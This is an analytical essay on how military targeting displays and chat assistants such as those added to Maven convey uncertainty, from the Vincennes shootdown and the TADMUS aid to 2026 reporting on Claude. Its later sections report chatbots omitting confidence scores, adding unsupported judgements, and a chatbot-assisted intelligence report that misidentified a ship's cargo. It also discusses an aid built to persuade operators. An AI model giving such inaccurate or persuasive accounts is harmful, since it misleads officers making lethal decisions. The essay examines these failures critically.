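In *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012) asked 72 people who studied or worked with maps to rate sets of symbols from 1 (illogical) to 7 (logical) as signs of uncertainty. Fuzzy edges, distance from the centre of a circle, and lightness each averaged above 5. Transparency, size and untidy arrangement averaged between 4 and 5. Colour saturation, which cartographers had often recommended, fell below 4, as did hue and shape. This suits military displays, which already use hue and shape to show identity and could add blurring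 to show uncertainty. The ratings do not show that people make better decisions with the higher-rated symbols.

In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) ran the test closest to the targeting problem. They first checked that people could sort and rank icons from five sets by how uncertain they looked, then used three of the sets in an experiment where participants identified contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. One group saw degraded icons with a numerical probability, another saw sharp icons with the probability, and a third saw only the degraded icons. The third group did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

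So people can use a blurred icon without a number beside it, which is useful on a screen too crowded for numbers. The experiment compared only ways of showing uncertainty. It did not include sharp icons without probabilities, the display that crews have commonly used, so it does not show how much any of the tested displays improves on hiding uncertainty.

*Displaying Uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) found few differences between formats in a different task, simulated stock-buying. In three experiments, participants saw the chance of a profit as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of them. They performed better when the scale had finer steps. In a fourth experiment, participants indicated how well each icon, phrase or number fitted different probabilities, and the resulting curves were very similar across formats.

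Buying shares differs greatly from judging aircraft, but the finding about steps probably applies to both, because coarse steps discard information whatever the subject. DOD's symbols offer only "unknown", "suspect" and "hostile" for a contact that might be an enemy, so two "suspect" contacts can look identical even when one scores above the commander's threshold for acting and the other below it. Finer steps help only as far as the classifier's calibration supports them, so five or six levels of blur may convey its precision more accurately than two decimal places.

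Degraded icons are also harder to see. Gardony and colleagues raise this concern about changing the box around a target to show uncertainty. *Uncertain Pointer*, a 2026 paper on selecting objects through augmented-reality glasses, gives a related reason not to blur the less likely candidates. If the system ranks the right object low, blurring hides what the user is looking for. The paper therefore uses marks that make candidates stand out to different degrees.

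The risk is greater in air defence. An attacker that the classifier scores at 0.15 could fade into the background just when a person needs to notice the classifier's mistake. A contact that nobody can identify may deserve more attention than one that is clearly hostile, but fading makes it harder to notice. Keeping the frame bright and blurring only the icon inside would reduce this risk, though the design would need testing.

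### Whether visible uncertainty makes people wait

*Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) found that players of a missile-defence game were more willing to fire when they could see uncertainty. The players decided whether to destroy moving objects before they reached a city, and had only uncertain classifications to tell them whether each object was a missile, a bird or a plane.

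One display showed a solid icon for the most likely type. Another made this icon more transparent when the classification was less certain. A third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. In a fourth condition, players could switch among these displays. Each condition came with or without numerical probabilities.

The displays can look very different for the same object. If something is 90% likely to be a bird, the second display shows a nearly solid bird, while the third shows a very faint missile. If it is 40% likely to be a missile, 35% a plane and 25% a bird, the solid display shows a missile even though the object is probably something else.

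Players did best when they could switch, and adding numbers made little difference. When they could see probabilities in either form, they engaged objects while they were still farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Showing the uncertainty apparently let players act on a moderate probability instead of waiting to be more certain.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Shooting a bird in a game does little harm, but the same willingness to fire early could be disastrous if the object might be an airliner. The advantage of switching seems more likely to carry over to real targeting, provided the officer has time to switch.

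In a second experiment, St. John and colleagues tested how people respond when uncertainty increases. They gave 120 Marines three tactical problems in which the size and make-up of an enemy unit were known, partly known or unknown. For each problem, the Marines could act as though the unit was small or as though it was large, or they could wait for more intelligence. Overall, they waited about a third of the time. The less experienced half, those below the median of 14 days in a command post, waited more often as uncertainty rose, while the more experienced half showed no such change.

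St. John and colleagues lean toward the view that experience made the Marines decisive, but the tactical problems had no correct answer, so the experienced Marines may have been judging well or ignoring a warning. In Kuwait in 2003, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The two experiments do not conflict, because the game varied how the screen displayed uncertainty and the tactical problems varied how much uncertainty there was. Together they give little reason to assume that an ellipse or a faded icon will make a crew more careful.

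### What fits on a map

Maps show relative position and movement better than prose does. An officer can see on a map that two aircraft are converging, that one has left a group, or that the only available interceptor is on the wrong side of the strait. A written description of the relative positions of even ten aircraft would be out of date before the officer finished reading it.

The advantage weakens as uncertainty marks accumulate. Kirschenbaum and colleagues warn that several ellipses could overlap in crowded waters. Their experiment showed only one contact, so it did not test this. DOD advises showing only essential extra information around a symbol and lets users reduce less interesting objects to dots. Both are sensible ways to keep a screen readable, but they can remove uncertainty marks when the airspace is busiest and mistaken identity is most likely.

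In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), one journalist described combining overlapping reports of fighting into a heat map, which shows where activity clusters without implying an exact count. Others mentioned hatching areas where control is uncertain. A headquarters could use both techniques to plan next week's operations, but a heat map would not help a watch officer decide about one particular aircraft.

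*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) cites earlier research in which readers took different messages from a map depending on how it showed uncertainty. So a navy that adds blurring or ellipses should test whether officers understand the symbols, and also which contacts they then challenge and which they ignore.

The reasons for an assessment are much harder to show on a map. DOD's format has a field for staff comments beside a symbol, but it holds only 20 characters. That is enough for "NO IFF, OFF AIRWAY", but not to add that the aircraft is in level flight, which counts against an attack, or that the radar reading is missing.

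A two-character code rates source quality. A letter from A to F rates the source's reliability, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility, so "B3" means a usually reliable source and a possibly true report. The code conveys more than most symbols do, but the officer still cannot tell from it whether the source was a radar, a pilot or an intercepted message, or whether three reports came from independent sources or from the same one.

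The symbols leave hardly any room for innocent explanations. The standard does use "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that is following air traffic rules or a recognised traffic pattern, which records both a suspicion and a reason to doubt it in one word. But track 4127 would not qualify because it is nine miles off the air route, and no symbol in the example stands for an airliner with a broken transponder that has turned to avoid a storm.

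## Checklists, evidence lists and earlier systems that gave reasons

Military software gave reasons for its advice decades before language models existed. In the 1990s the US Navy built a display that listed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat. The display came out of a research programme that began after a Navy ship shot down an airliner. In 2006 two Canadian researchers designed an aid that could answer an officer's objections.

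### What the crew of the *Vincennes* could not easily see

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. The ship hit the Airbus with missiles seven minutes after picking it up on radar. All 290 people aboard died, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

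According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain received correct altitudes for the airliner until it was about 15 miles away. Then the crew member who coordinated tactical information reported that it was descending, and three colleagues believed the same. The captain ordered the missile launch 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner had climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles struck.

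The text readout for a selected track gave only the current altitude, so an operator had to remember the previous figure and subtract to notice a climb, perhaps while cycling through several other contacts. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) counts this missing history among the causes of the mistake. In his review of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the large screens mark a contact as "ascending" or "descending". He also wanted the most important data on those screens, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

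Better altitude symbols might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that altitude information alone would have been decisive. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this one was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe was writing in defense of the captain's decision, so his view deserves some caution.

The crew also misidentified the aircraft. One operator announced that it was an F-14 fighter after his console registered a military IFF reply, which the airliner was not sending. He had set the console to search around Bandar Abbas and may have picked up another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact could be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The text display had fields for identity, course, speed, altitude and IFF replies, but no field for an alternative explanation.

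The mistaken account of the plane's flight persisted after the engagement. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### How officers recognise a threat

After the shootdown, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Navy was also concerned about the opposite error. In 1987 the captain of the USS *Stark* had judged an approaching aircraft harmless, and it attacked, killing members of his crew.

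Hutchins and colleagues first tested officers on a simulation of the existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. On average they carried out half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most of their errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to take defensive measures once it was close enough to fire. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) add in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and mixed up climbing and descending aircraft.

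The designers also drew on an analysis of 14 real incidents involving officers on Aegis cruisers, the same type of ship as the *Vincennes*. It covered 103 judgements about what was happening. In 87% of them, officers matched features, meaning they recognised the situation as one they had met before. In only about 13 judgements, or 12% (Hutchins and colleagues give 13%), they built a story, a chain of causes that could explain facts that did not fit together.

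On these figures, a watch officer would rarely need a paragraph of reasons, because recognition is quick and a picture supports it well. But the rare cases can still be important. Officers build stories when the evidence conflicts, as it does when an airliner looks like an attacker.

### The TADMUS display

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes each of the six parts of the first version of the display.

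| Module | What the officer saw |
| --- | --- |
| Track summary | One aircraft's course, speed, altitude and range, and the software's verdict of "threat" or "non-threat" |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's altitude and distance over time, with the ranges at which it and the ship could fire |
| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, running from the earliest to the latest useful moment, with colours for done and not done |
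| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares marking eight measurements as a fit, a misfit or unknown for a typical threat or non-threat |
| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts in order, the next action due on each, and the latest alert |
| Basis for Assessment | The evidence for and against the software's verdict, the missing data, and the assumptions needed to accept it |

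The track history graph dealt directly with the *Vincennes* problem, because a climb appeared as a rising line. The response manager addressed the omissions.

Hutchins and colleagues distinguish "status" displays, which show what is happening, from "command" displays, which tell the user what to do without showing why. They cite research in which people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons before trusting it. The response manager combined the two. It named an action, such as jamming, and a moving pointer showed that the aircraft had reached the distance at which jamming would work.

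Basis for Assessment went furthest in giving reasons. Its designers borrowed from research on jurors, who arrange testimony into a story and choose the verdict that fits it. Jurors are more confident in a story that covers the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative. An officer who settles early on "attacker" may therefore stay confident because nobody has stated an alternative.

The software worked from a fixed set of possible conclusions, and each piece of data pointed to one of them. For any conclusion, it listed the data that pointed there as support and the data that pointed elsewhere as counter-evidence. It then listed assumptions that would explain the counter-evidence away. For track 4127, the silent aircraft in the invented example, the two lists might look like this:

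| | Threat | Non-threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for | No IFF reply; nine miles outside the air route; closing on own ship | Level flight |
| Evidence against | Level flight | No IFF reply; nine miles outside the air route; closing on own ship |
| Unknown | Radar emissions | Radar emissions |
| Assumptions | The pilot is silent on purpose; the aircraft carries a weapon it can release from 14,000 feet | The transponder has failed; bad weather or a navigation error took the aircraft off its route |

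In the invented paragraph, the possible weapon release was the reason for dismissing the level flight. The table lists it as an assumption, so an officer can see that nobody has checked it. The officer can also use an assumption to decide what to do next. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, a track counts as a threat only if it carries a weapon, so a commander could send a friendly aircraft to look.

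An assumptions line might also have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003. To accept their screen's label, they had to believe that Iraq had fired an anti-radiation missile at them, and an officer who read that assumption might have doubted it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, a list built from the ship's own data would have included the airliner's climb. It would probably have left out the false military reply, because the main system recorded only the airliner's true reply. But the crew had heard "F-14" spoken aloud, and someone would still have had to read the list in those few minutes and believe it over a colleague.

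Sorting each fact under one conclusion also oversimplifies the evidence. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers generally treat an aircraft below 10,000 feet as more of a potential threat and one above 20,000 feet as no threat, while altitudes in between are hard to interpret. Track 4127 is at 14,000 feet, so its altitude is weak evidence for any conclusion until an officer combines it with other facts. About a dozen variables can matter.

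### What happened when officers used it

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display on eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, in a balanced order. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

At set moments the experimenters asked each team which contacts mattered most, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats (p < 0.05). They talked less because they didn't have to ask one another for as much basic data.

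None of these measures covers the mistake that prompted the programme, wrongly engaging friendly or neutral aircraft, and the paper gives no count of such engagements. Officers rated Basis for Assessment highly as a way to avoid them, but a rating after a simulation is much weaker evidence than a fall in wrong engagements would be. Teams also warned or illuminated (locked a radar onto) about as many aircraft with the display as without it. The researchers suggest that commanders with a good picture of the situation may hold back from such provocative steps, but this would better explain a drop in warnings and illuminations than the lack of change.

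The trial also can't show whether the written reasons helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to test modules separately. Observers noted once a minute what the officers were looking at. In 66% of these samples it was the new display, mostly its upper half, which held the track summary, the history graph and the response manager. Basis for Assessment was in the lower half. Officers rated the text-heavy modules, especially the list of alerts, as harder to use than the graphical ones. They found the evidence list a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. So the graphs and reminders may have produced most of the improvement, and the evidence list may have helped only in a few hard cases or not at all.

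Eight teams is a small sample, and at least one of the statistical tests appears to treat 16 comparisons from those teams as independent. A later, larger experiment would not have isolated the effect of the evidence list either. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight teams that had the display and over five hours of extra training with eight teams that had neither.

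The officers' remark about time is the result most relevant to chat interfaces. They found text harder to use than pictures, even though they were experienced, the layout was fixed, and the text came in short entries that they could learn to find. A paragraph that a language model words differently each time would probably be even harder to scan, though it might explain a conflict in the evidence better than a list does.

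### Software that explained itself and answered back

A small Air Force experiment tested whether targeting specialists could work out why software had chosen its targets. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, gave eight specialists a ranked list of enemy airbases to attack, supposedly the output of an expert system. The system valued a target by the number of enemy flights an attack would prevent for each friendly flight it cost:

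value = enemy sorties prevented / friendly sorties required.

All eight participants could consult the expert estimates behind these numbers. Half also received a one-page summary of the system's steps. When asked which factors had raised a target's position on the list, those with the summary gave 105 correct answers out of 136, and the others gave 86. With four people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

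The researchers had also given half of the participants maps, expecting them to rely on these as targeting specialists usually did, but the participants almost never looked at the maps. The question was why one base outranked another, and they could answer it faster from a table with the bases side by side than from a map showing where each base was.

After marking the answers, Tolcott and colleagues noticed that the system gave a high value to attacking aircraft parked in the open even at bases with only one or two of them, which no sensible planner would do. A participant who understood the system perfectly would have scored a point for repeating this error. The researchers reran the analysis without those items, but the problem goes beyond their experiment. A clear and accurate account of how software reached its advice can help a reader understand the software without helping them judge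 whether to attack.

Participants often worked out their own answer, by their own criteria, and then questioned the system's. In *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, Irandoust and Benaskeur designed an aid around this kind of disagreement, which they call an "expectation failure". They were concerned that a stressed officer who expects one recommendation and gets another may reject good advice.

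Irandoust and Benaskeur started from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, data support a claim through a warrant, a rule that justifies inferring the claim from the data. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier indicates how strong the support is, and a rebuttal lists exceptions. They found this too static for a warship, because an officer may accept the rule and still object that the crew could change the circumstances, for example by turning the ship. So they added a sequence of argument, objection and response.

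Suppose two missiles are approaching, and A is more dangerous than B. The officer expects to engage A first, but the aid recommends B. It has given each target a score, E, that reflects how many ways the ship has of engaging it at a given time. An order of engagement gets the product of two scores, one for the first target now and one for the second target after the first engagement ends:

E(A then B) = E(A, now) × E(B, after engaging A)

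E(B then A) = E(B, now) × E(A, after engaging B).

If B will be in the blind zone of the ship's fire-control radar by the time the crew has dealt with A, B's later score is zero, and so is the product for "A then B". If the crew can still reach A after engaging B, the product for "B then A" is above zero. The aid can therefore give a specific reason for a surprising recommendation.

While it calculates, the aid stores every constraint that the officer's preferred plan would violate. Some are fixed, such as the rules of engagement or a lack of ammunition. If one of these applies, the aid presents only that constraint. The crew could relax other constraints by waiting, moving the ship or reassigning a radar. For these, the aid first presents the arguments that answer the most likely objections and keeps the rest in reserve. If the officer proposes waiting until the target leaves the blind zone,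 the aid might respond that the target will also have left weapon range. If the officer proposes turning the ship, the aid might respond that there is no time, or that the turn would put a more dangerous target in the blind zone.

This resembles a chat interface with prepared replies instead of generated ones. Each reply corresponds to a constraint that the software has calculated, so it is easier to check than free-form reasoning. But Irandoust and Benaskeur wrote that the system "has to convince" the operator, and they ranked arguments partly by persuasive power. Their design includes answers to objections but no step in which a good objection changes the recommendation. They also reported no test with users, so the work doesn't show whether the system would improve officers' decisions or only reduce their objections. The worked example begins after the ship has classified both objects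 as hostile, so the explanations would come too late to prevent an airliner from being misclassified.

### Arranging the evidence

The TADMUS designers hoped that a visible list of counter-evidence would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Their trial did not measure whether it did. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when displays made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit.

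The layout of evidence seems to matter as well as its content. In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2008), Cook and Smallman gave 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists cases with balanced sets of supporting and conflicting evidence. Participants picked too much supporting evidence in every condition, but they chose more evenly when a graphical layout showed how each item related to the hypothesis than when they read the items as text. They still ranked the most supportive evidence as the most important.

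Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, studied Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts use a grid to compare each item of evidence with several explanations. Among 161 people, those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias. The technique's usual grid, with hypotheses in columns, did not have the same benefit. One possible reason is that people read along rows, and a row that follows one hypothesis through all the evidence makes it harder to skip items that don't fit.

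Both experiments involved analysts' work, in which people have time to select and compare evidence. A watch officer may have only a minute, and the software behind a targeting interface has usually already selected the evidence. The direction of the effect probably applies to targeting interfaces better than its size does. A navy that adopts an evidence table should test several arrangements of it rather than assume that any table will work.

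### What a checklist catches and what it misses

A checklist is the shortest way to give reasons. Its main strength is that every item stays on the screen whatever the answer. A writer who finds no radar reading can leave radar out of a paragraph, and readers will rarely notice the omission. A checklist with the line "military radar emissions: unknown" keeps the gap visible, so an officer can ask someone to fill it. It also shows any conditions that an aircraft fails to meet. Checklists could also remind officers of required actions, half of which they omitted under pressure in the Navy's baseline tests.

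The trouble starts when someone counts the ticks. How much an item should change an officer's mind depends on how much more common it is among hostile aircraft than among others:

new odds of hostile = old odds × P(item | hostile) / P(item | not hostile).

A checklist would mark both a missing IFF reply and a course towards the ship as "met", even if one were much stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of others fail to answer IFF, while 90% of hostile aircraft and 45% of others fly towards the ship. The missing reply would then multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 19, while the course would only double them.

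Crowe also gave the clues in the *Vincennes* case unequal weight. He thought a military IFF reply meant little by itself, since an attacker might send a civilian reply or none. He called an aircraft's position in an air corridor "secondary information at best", because corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker might choose to fly in one. But he thought a change in altitude could be a "significant indicator" in context.

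Ticked items can also overlap in the information they give. Under the formula, an officer can multiply the ratios for several items only if each adds separate information. An electrical failure could silence an airliner's transponder and also disable the equipment that keeps it on course. The checklist would then show two signs of an attack with the same innocent cause. Crew members' judgments may also depend on one another. Four of the *Vincennes* crew believed that the airliner was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently.

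A yes-or-no item also hides how close a contact came to meeting the criterion. The airliner took off 27 minutes late. The item "matches a scheduled flight" would correctly have been marked "no", although delays of that length are ordinary. A short note giving the 27 minutes would have let an officer judge whether the contact could be a delayed flight.

Hutchins and colleagues warn of a "checklist mentality", in which officers work through the items and stop using their initiative. An officer may treat a completed list as permission to act, or never look for a clue that the list leaves out. Adding items helps only up to a point, because a list of thirty items takes too long to read and people learn to tick them without checking.

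The comparison with normal values was the part of the TADMUS display most like a plain checklist. Its coloured squares showed which measurements fitted a typical threat. Officers did not much like it or use it as the designers had intended, and the team dropped it from the next version. The team kept Basis for Assessment, which also showed the assumptions officers would have to make.

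## Chat interfaces that argue for a recommendation

The naval aid that Irandoust and Benaskeur designed could give only the reasons its software had calculated. A chat interface can respond to nearly any question about a contact, including ones its designers never thought of, because a language model writes each answer from the text it receives. The officer sees the answer but usually not that text, so an important number or date can be missing with nothing on the screen to show it.

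### From question to paragraph

A language model is trained on text collected months or years earlier, so on its own it has no information about an aircraft that took off this morning. Engineers have to connect it to the databases that hold tracks, reports and target lists. Commercial chat systems commonly work in four steps, and public descriptions of military systems fit that pattern, although militaries keep most details secret.

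The officer types a question, and software sends it to the model along with standing instructions, earlier messages and perhaps the number of the track selected on the map. The officer's wording matters because asking "Why is 4127 hostile?" instead of "What is 4127?" invites reasons for one conclusion and leaves less room for evidence against it.

The model then requests data. For structured records such as tracks, it generates a tool call, a short command that lists the fields to look up, and ordinary software retrieves them. If the command lists only position, speed, altitude and IFF status, the model doesn't receive the classification score or the time of the last update. Some software also leaves empty fields out of its reply, so a missing radar reading isn't marked in the data the model receives.

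Written reports need a different method, called retrieval. Software splits the reports into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and compares the question's list, q, with each passage's list, d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. A result near 1 means a close match. The software passes the best few matches, perhaps five, to the model. The formula doesn't measure a passage's age or its source's reliability, so a two-year-old report can come first. The sixth-best passage never reaches the model, even if it matches almost as well as the fifth. Designers can add a date filter, but an old report that still matters may drop out.

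In the third step, the model writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each from those likely to follow the instructions, the data and the text so far. Even if the model has received the score and every date, it can write "hostile" without the 0.72 or leave out that a field is blank.

The reasons in the answer may also have little to do with how the label was produced. A separate classifier computed the 0.72 from measurements. The language model receives the label and some of the same facts, and writes a plausible explanation of how the facts lead to the label. Even if the classifier relied mainly on the aircraft's speed, the explanation may start with the silent transponder.

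The main advantage of chat over a written summary is that an officer can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the aircraft might be an airliner, and the model can request more data. But the model's first answer is then part of its input. In a long conversation, the software may also cut or condense older material, including the original records, so a later answer can be based on the model's earlier prose. The first answer also stays on the screen while the aircraft keeps moving, so "42 nautical miles out" is off by six miles after one minute.

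### Track 4127 in the chat window

The invented paragraph about track 4127 could have lost information at several of these steps. Suppose the ship's systems held the following, including the report of a broken transponder that another ship had picked up:

| Item | What the systems hold | What the paragraph contains | Where the rest dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Hostile, 0.72 | "Hostile" | Writing: the model received the score and omitted it |
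| IFF | Three unanswered interrogations, the latest 50 seconds ago | "Has not answered IFF interrogation" | Tool call: the command did not request the number or time |
| Air route | Nine miles outside a route on a chart 14 months old | "Nine miles outside the nearest commercial airlane" | Tool call: the software returned only a distance |
| Radar emissions | No usable reading | "Radar emissions remain unidentified" | Writing: the model turned a blank into a description |
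| Other ship's message | The pilot reported a broken transponder an hour ago | Nothing | Retrieval: the chat software cannot search the message system |

The officer could recover some of this information with follow-up questions. If the officer asks how old the route data is, a second tool call may return the chart's date, and someone can check whether the authorities have moved the route since. But the officer has to think to ask, whereas the Navy's TADMUS display had a permanent place for missing data.

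The last row is harder to fix. Many chat systems link each sentence to the records behind it, so an officer can check the facts in the paragraph, but the links don't lead to messages the software never found. An officer who asks about transponder trouble may be told that there are no such reports. That would be accurate for the systems the software searched, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a fact about the aircraft. Listing the systems it searched and those it could not reach would make this mistake less likely.

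### Palantir's 2023 demonstration

Palantir, the software company behind the Maven Smart System, published a video in 2023 showing how an analyst might use a chat assistant in a ground war. The assistant described an enemy unit as "likely" an armour battalion. *A military chatbot can create battle plans* recounts that the user confirmed a tank was there and then asked for three courses of action. The assistant suggested sending a fighter jet, firing long-range artillery, or deploying infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. The user sent these up for review, and the commander approved the infantry. The system then generated a battle plan with a route to the tank, and the commander ordered a specialist to jam the tank's communications.

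The scenario was fictional and showed capabilities that Palantir planned to build, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. So the video is evidence of how the company wanted the interface to work, not of what soldiers had in 2023.

Even as a sketch, the example shows where a chat interface can drop uncertainty. Confirming one tank does not confirm a battalion, which would have dozens. The infantry sent to destroy a lone tank could meet many more, or the tank could belong to a much smaller unit. By the time the commander chooses among three ways to attack, the screen may no longer show that the enemy unit's identity is uncertain.

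All three suggestions were also attacks. A commander can always reject all three, but listing "keep watching" as an option makes it easier to choose. The Marines tested by St. John and colleagues often chose to wait when they had that option.

### Maven's map and its language-model tools

Maven's main interface is a map. According to CSIS, computer-vision software finds possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draws a yellow box around each one. The user can select a target, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can also propose and rank these options. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects.

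The language-model tools were added to this map. CSIS names three, citing unpublished Palantir documents. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build and release functions that call a language model.

Because of that flexibility, Maven probably has no single chat format. Two headquarters could write different instructions or connect different databases and get different paragraphs about the same target. One might include the age of the intelligence while the other omits it.

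A detection may also pass through several programs before it becomes a sentence. In March 2026 Palantir described an example in which Maven loaded detections from drone sensors into an assistant, which recommended what to do next. Any score the drone's software attaches to a detection reaches the officer only if every program along the way passes it on.

The same month, a US defense official described to MIT Technology Review how a chatbot might rank targets. The magazine's article, *A defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*, calls this a "new interpretative layer" on top of Maven. According to the article, users have to inspect and interpret Maven's map themselves, whereas a chatbot's text is easier to access but harder to verify.

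The contrast depends on whether the user can easily get to the evidence. It is strong for Maven's video detections, where the yellow box is drawn around the vehicle in the footage, so an analyst who doubts the label "tank" can look for themselves. A sentence about a tank doesn't allow this check unless it links to the image. The contrast is weaker for air defence, where a red symbol on the map is no easier to verify than the word "hostile".

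Ranked lists are also hard to check. If a planner asks for the ten most urgent of 300 targets, checking that the list has the right ten means looking at the 290 the model left out. On a map, the planner could at least see that those 290 exist.

### Does the model recommend targets?

Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered Maven's language tools during the 2026 war with Iran, and published accounts differ on what it did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, drawing on reporting by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes Claude as an add-on that helps to synchronise Maven's other components and simplifies the operator's work, but does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) similarly reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

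Other accounts give Claude a larger role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude for "target identification" as well as intelligence assessments and simulated battles. According to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, planners can use tools such as Claude to generate target lists from Maven's database, then reorder them by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction.

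These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A model that only sorts a database does not create the targets in it. But when the database holds thousands of candidates and planners have time to examine only a few hundred, the order largely determines which ones they consider, so ranking a target near the top effectively recommends it. The measure used for sorting can also hide weak intelligence. For example, sorting by the chance of destruction would put a building with a 90% chance and an eight-year-old file above one with an 80% chance and a file from last week.

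Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promising that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That may well be true, but the promise leaves open how much the software influences which targets those humans see.

The dispute has a more practical version for the officer reading the answer, who has to work out which program produced each judgement. Maven already had software that detects objects and software that ranks weapons, so a recommendation in the chat window could come from either of these or from the language model. In the paragraph about track 4127, the classifier supplied "hostile", while the language model added the closing judgement that an innocent explanation is "unlikely", which no classifier had calculated. Both are worded with the same confidence, so the officer has little chance of telling them apart unless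 the interface marks the source of each.

### New models and agents

The model behind Maven's chat tools may have changed already or may yet change. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, would become available in Maven.

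Vincent (2026) reported on 31 August, in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, that the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal its staff use for general work. That portal is not a targeting interface, so the report does not show which model Maven's users will get.

Changing the model would matter to an officer even if the screen looked the same. From the same data on track 4127, one model might include the 0.72 and another might write "probably hostile". A navy that had tested its officers' responses to the first model's answers would need to repeat the test with the second.

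*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief put the number of systems Maven has replaced at "six, eight, ten". Having fewer screens should make it easier to find whatever Maven contains, but staff who no longer open the older systems are less likely to come across a record that was never added to Maven.

Vendors are also adding agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised promotional material from the company Scale AI about agents that help staff at two US commands plan operations and build simulations. An agent may make dozens of tool calls and write several intermediate summaries before the user sees anything. Any of these summaries could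 leave out a score or a date, although an agent could also use one of its steps to check how old the evidence is.

### When the answer leaves the chat window

When someone copies a chatbot's answer into another document, readers may also not know that it came from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A special operations analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. According to the excerpts of the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials looked into the report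 just before the operation and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

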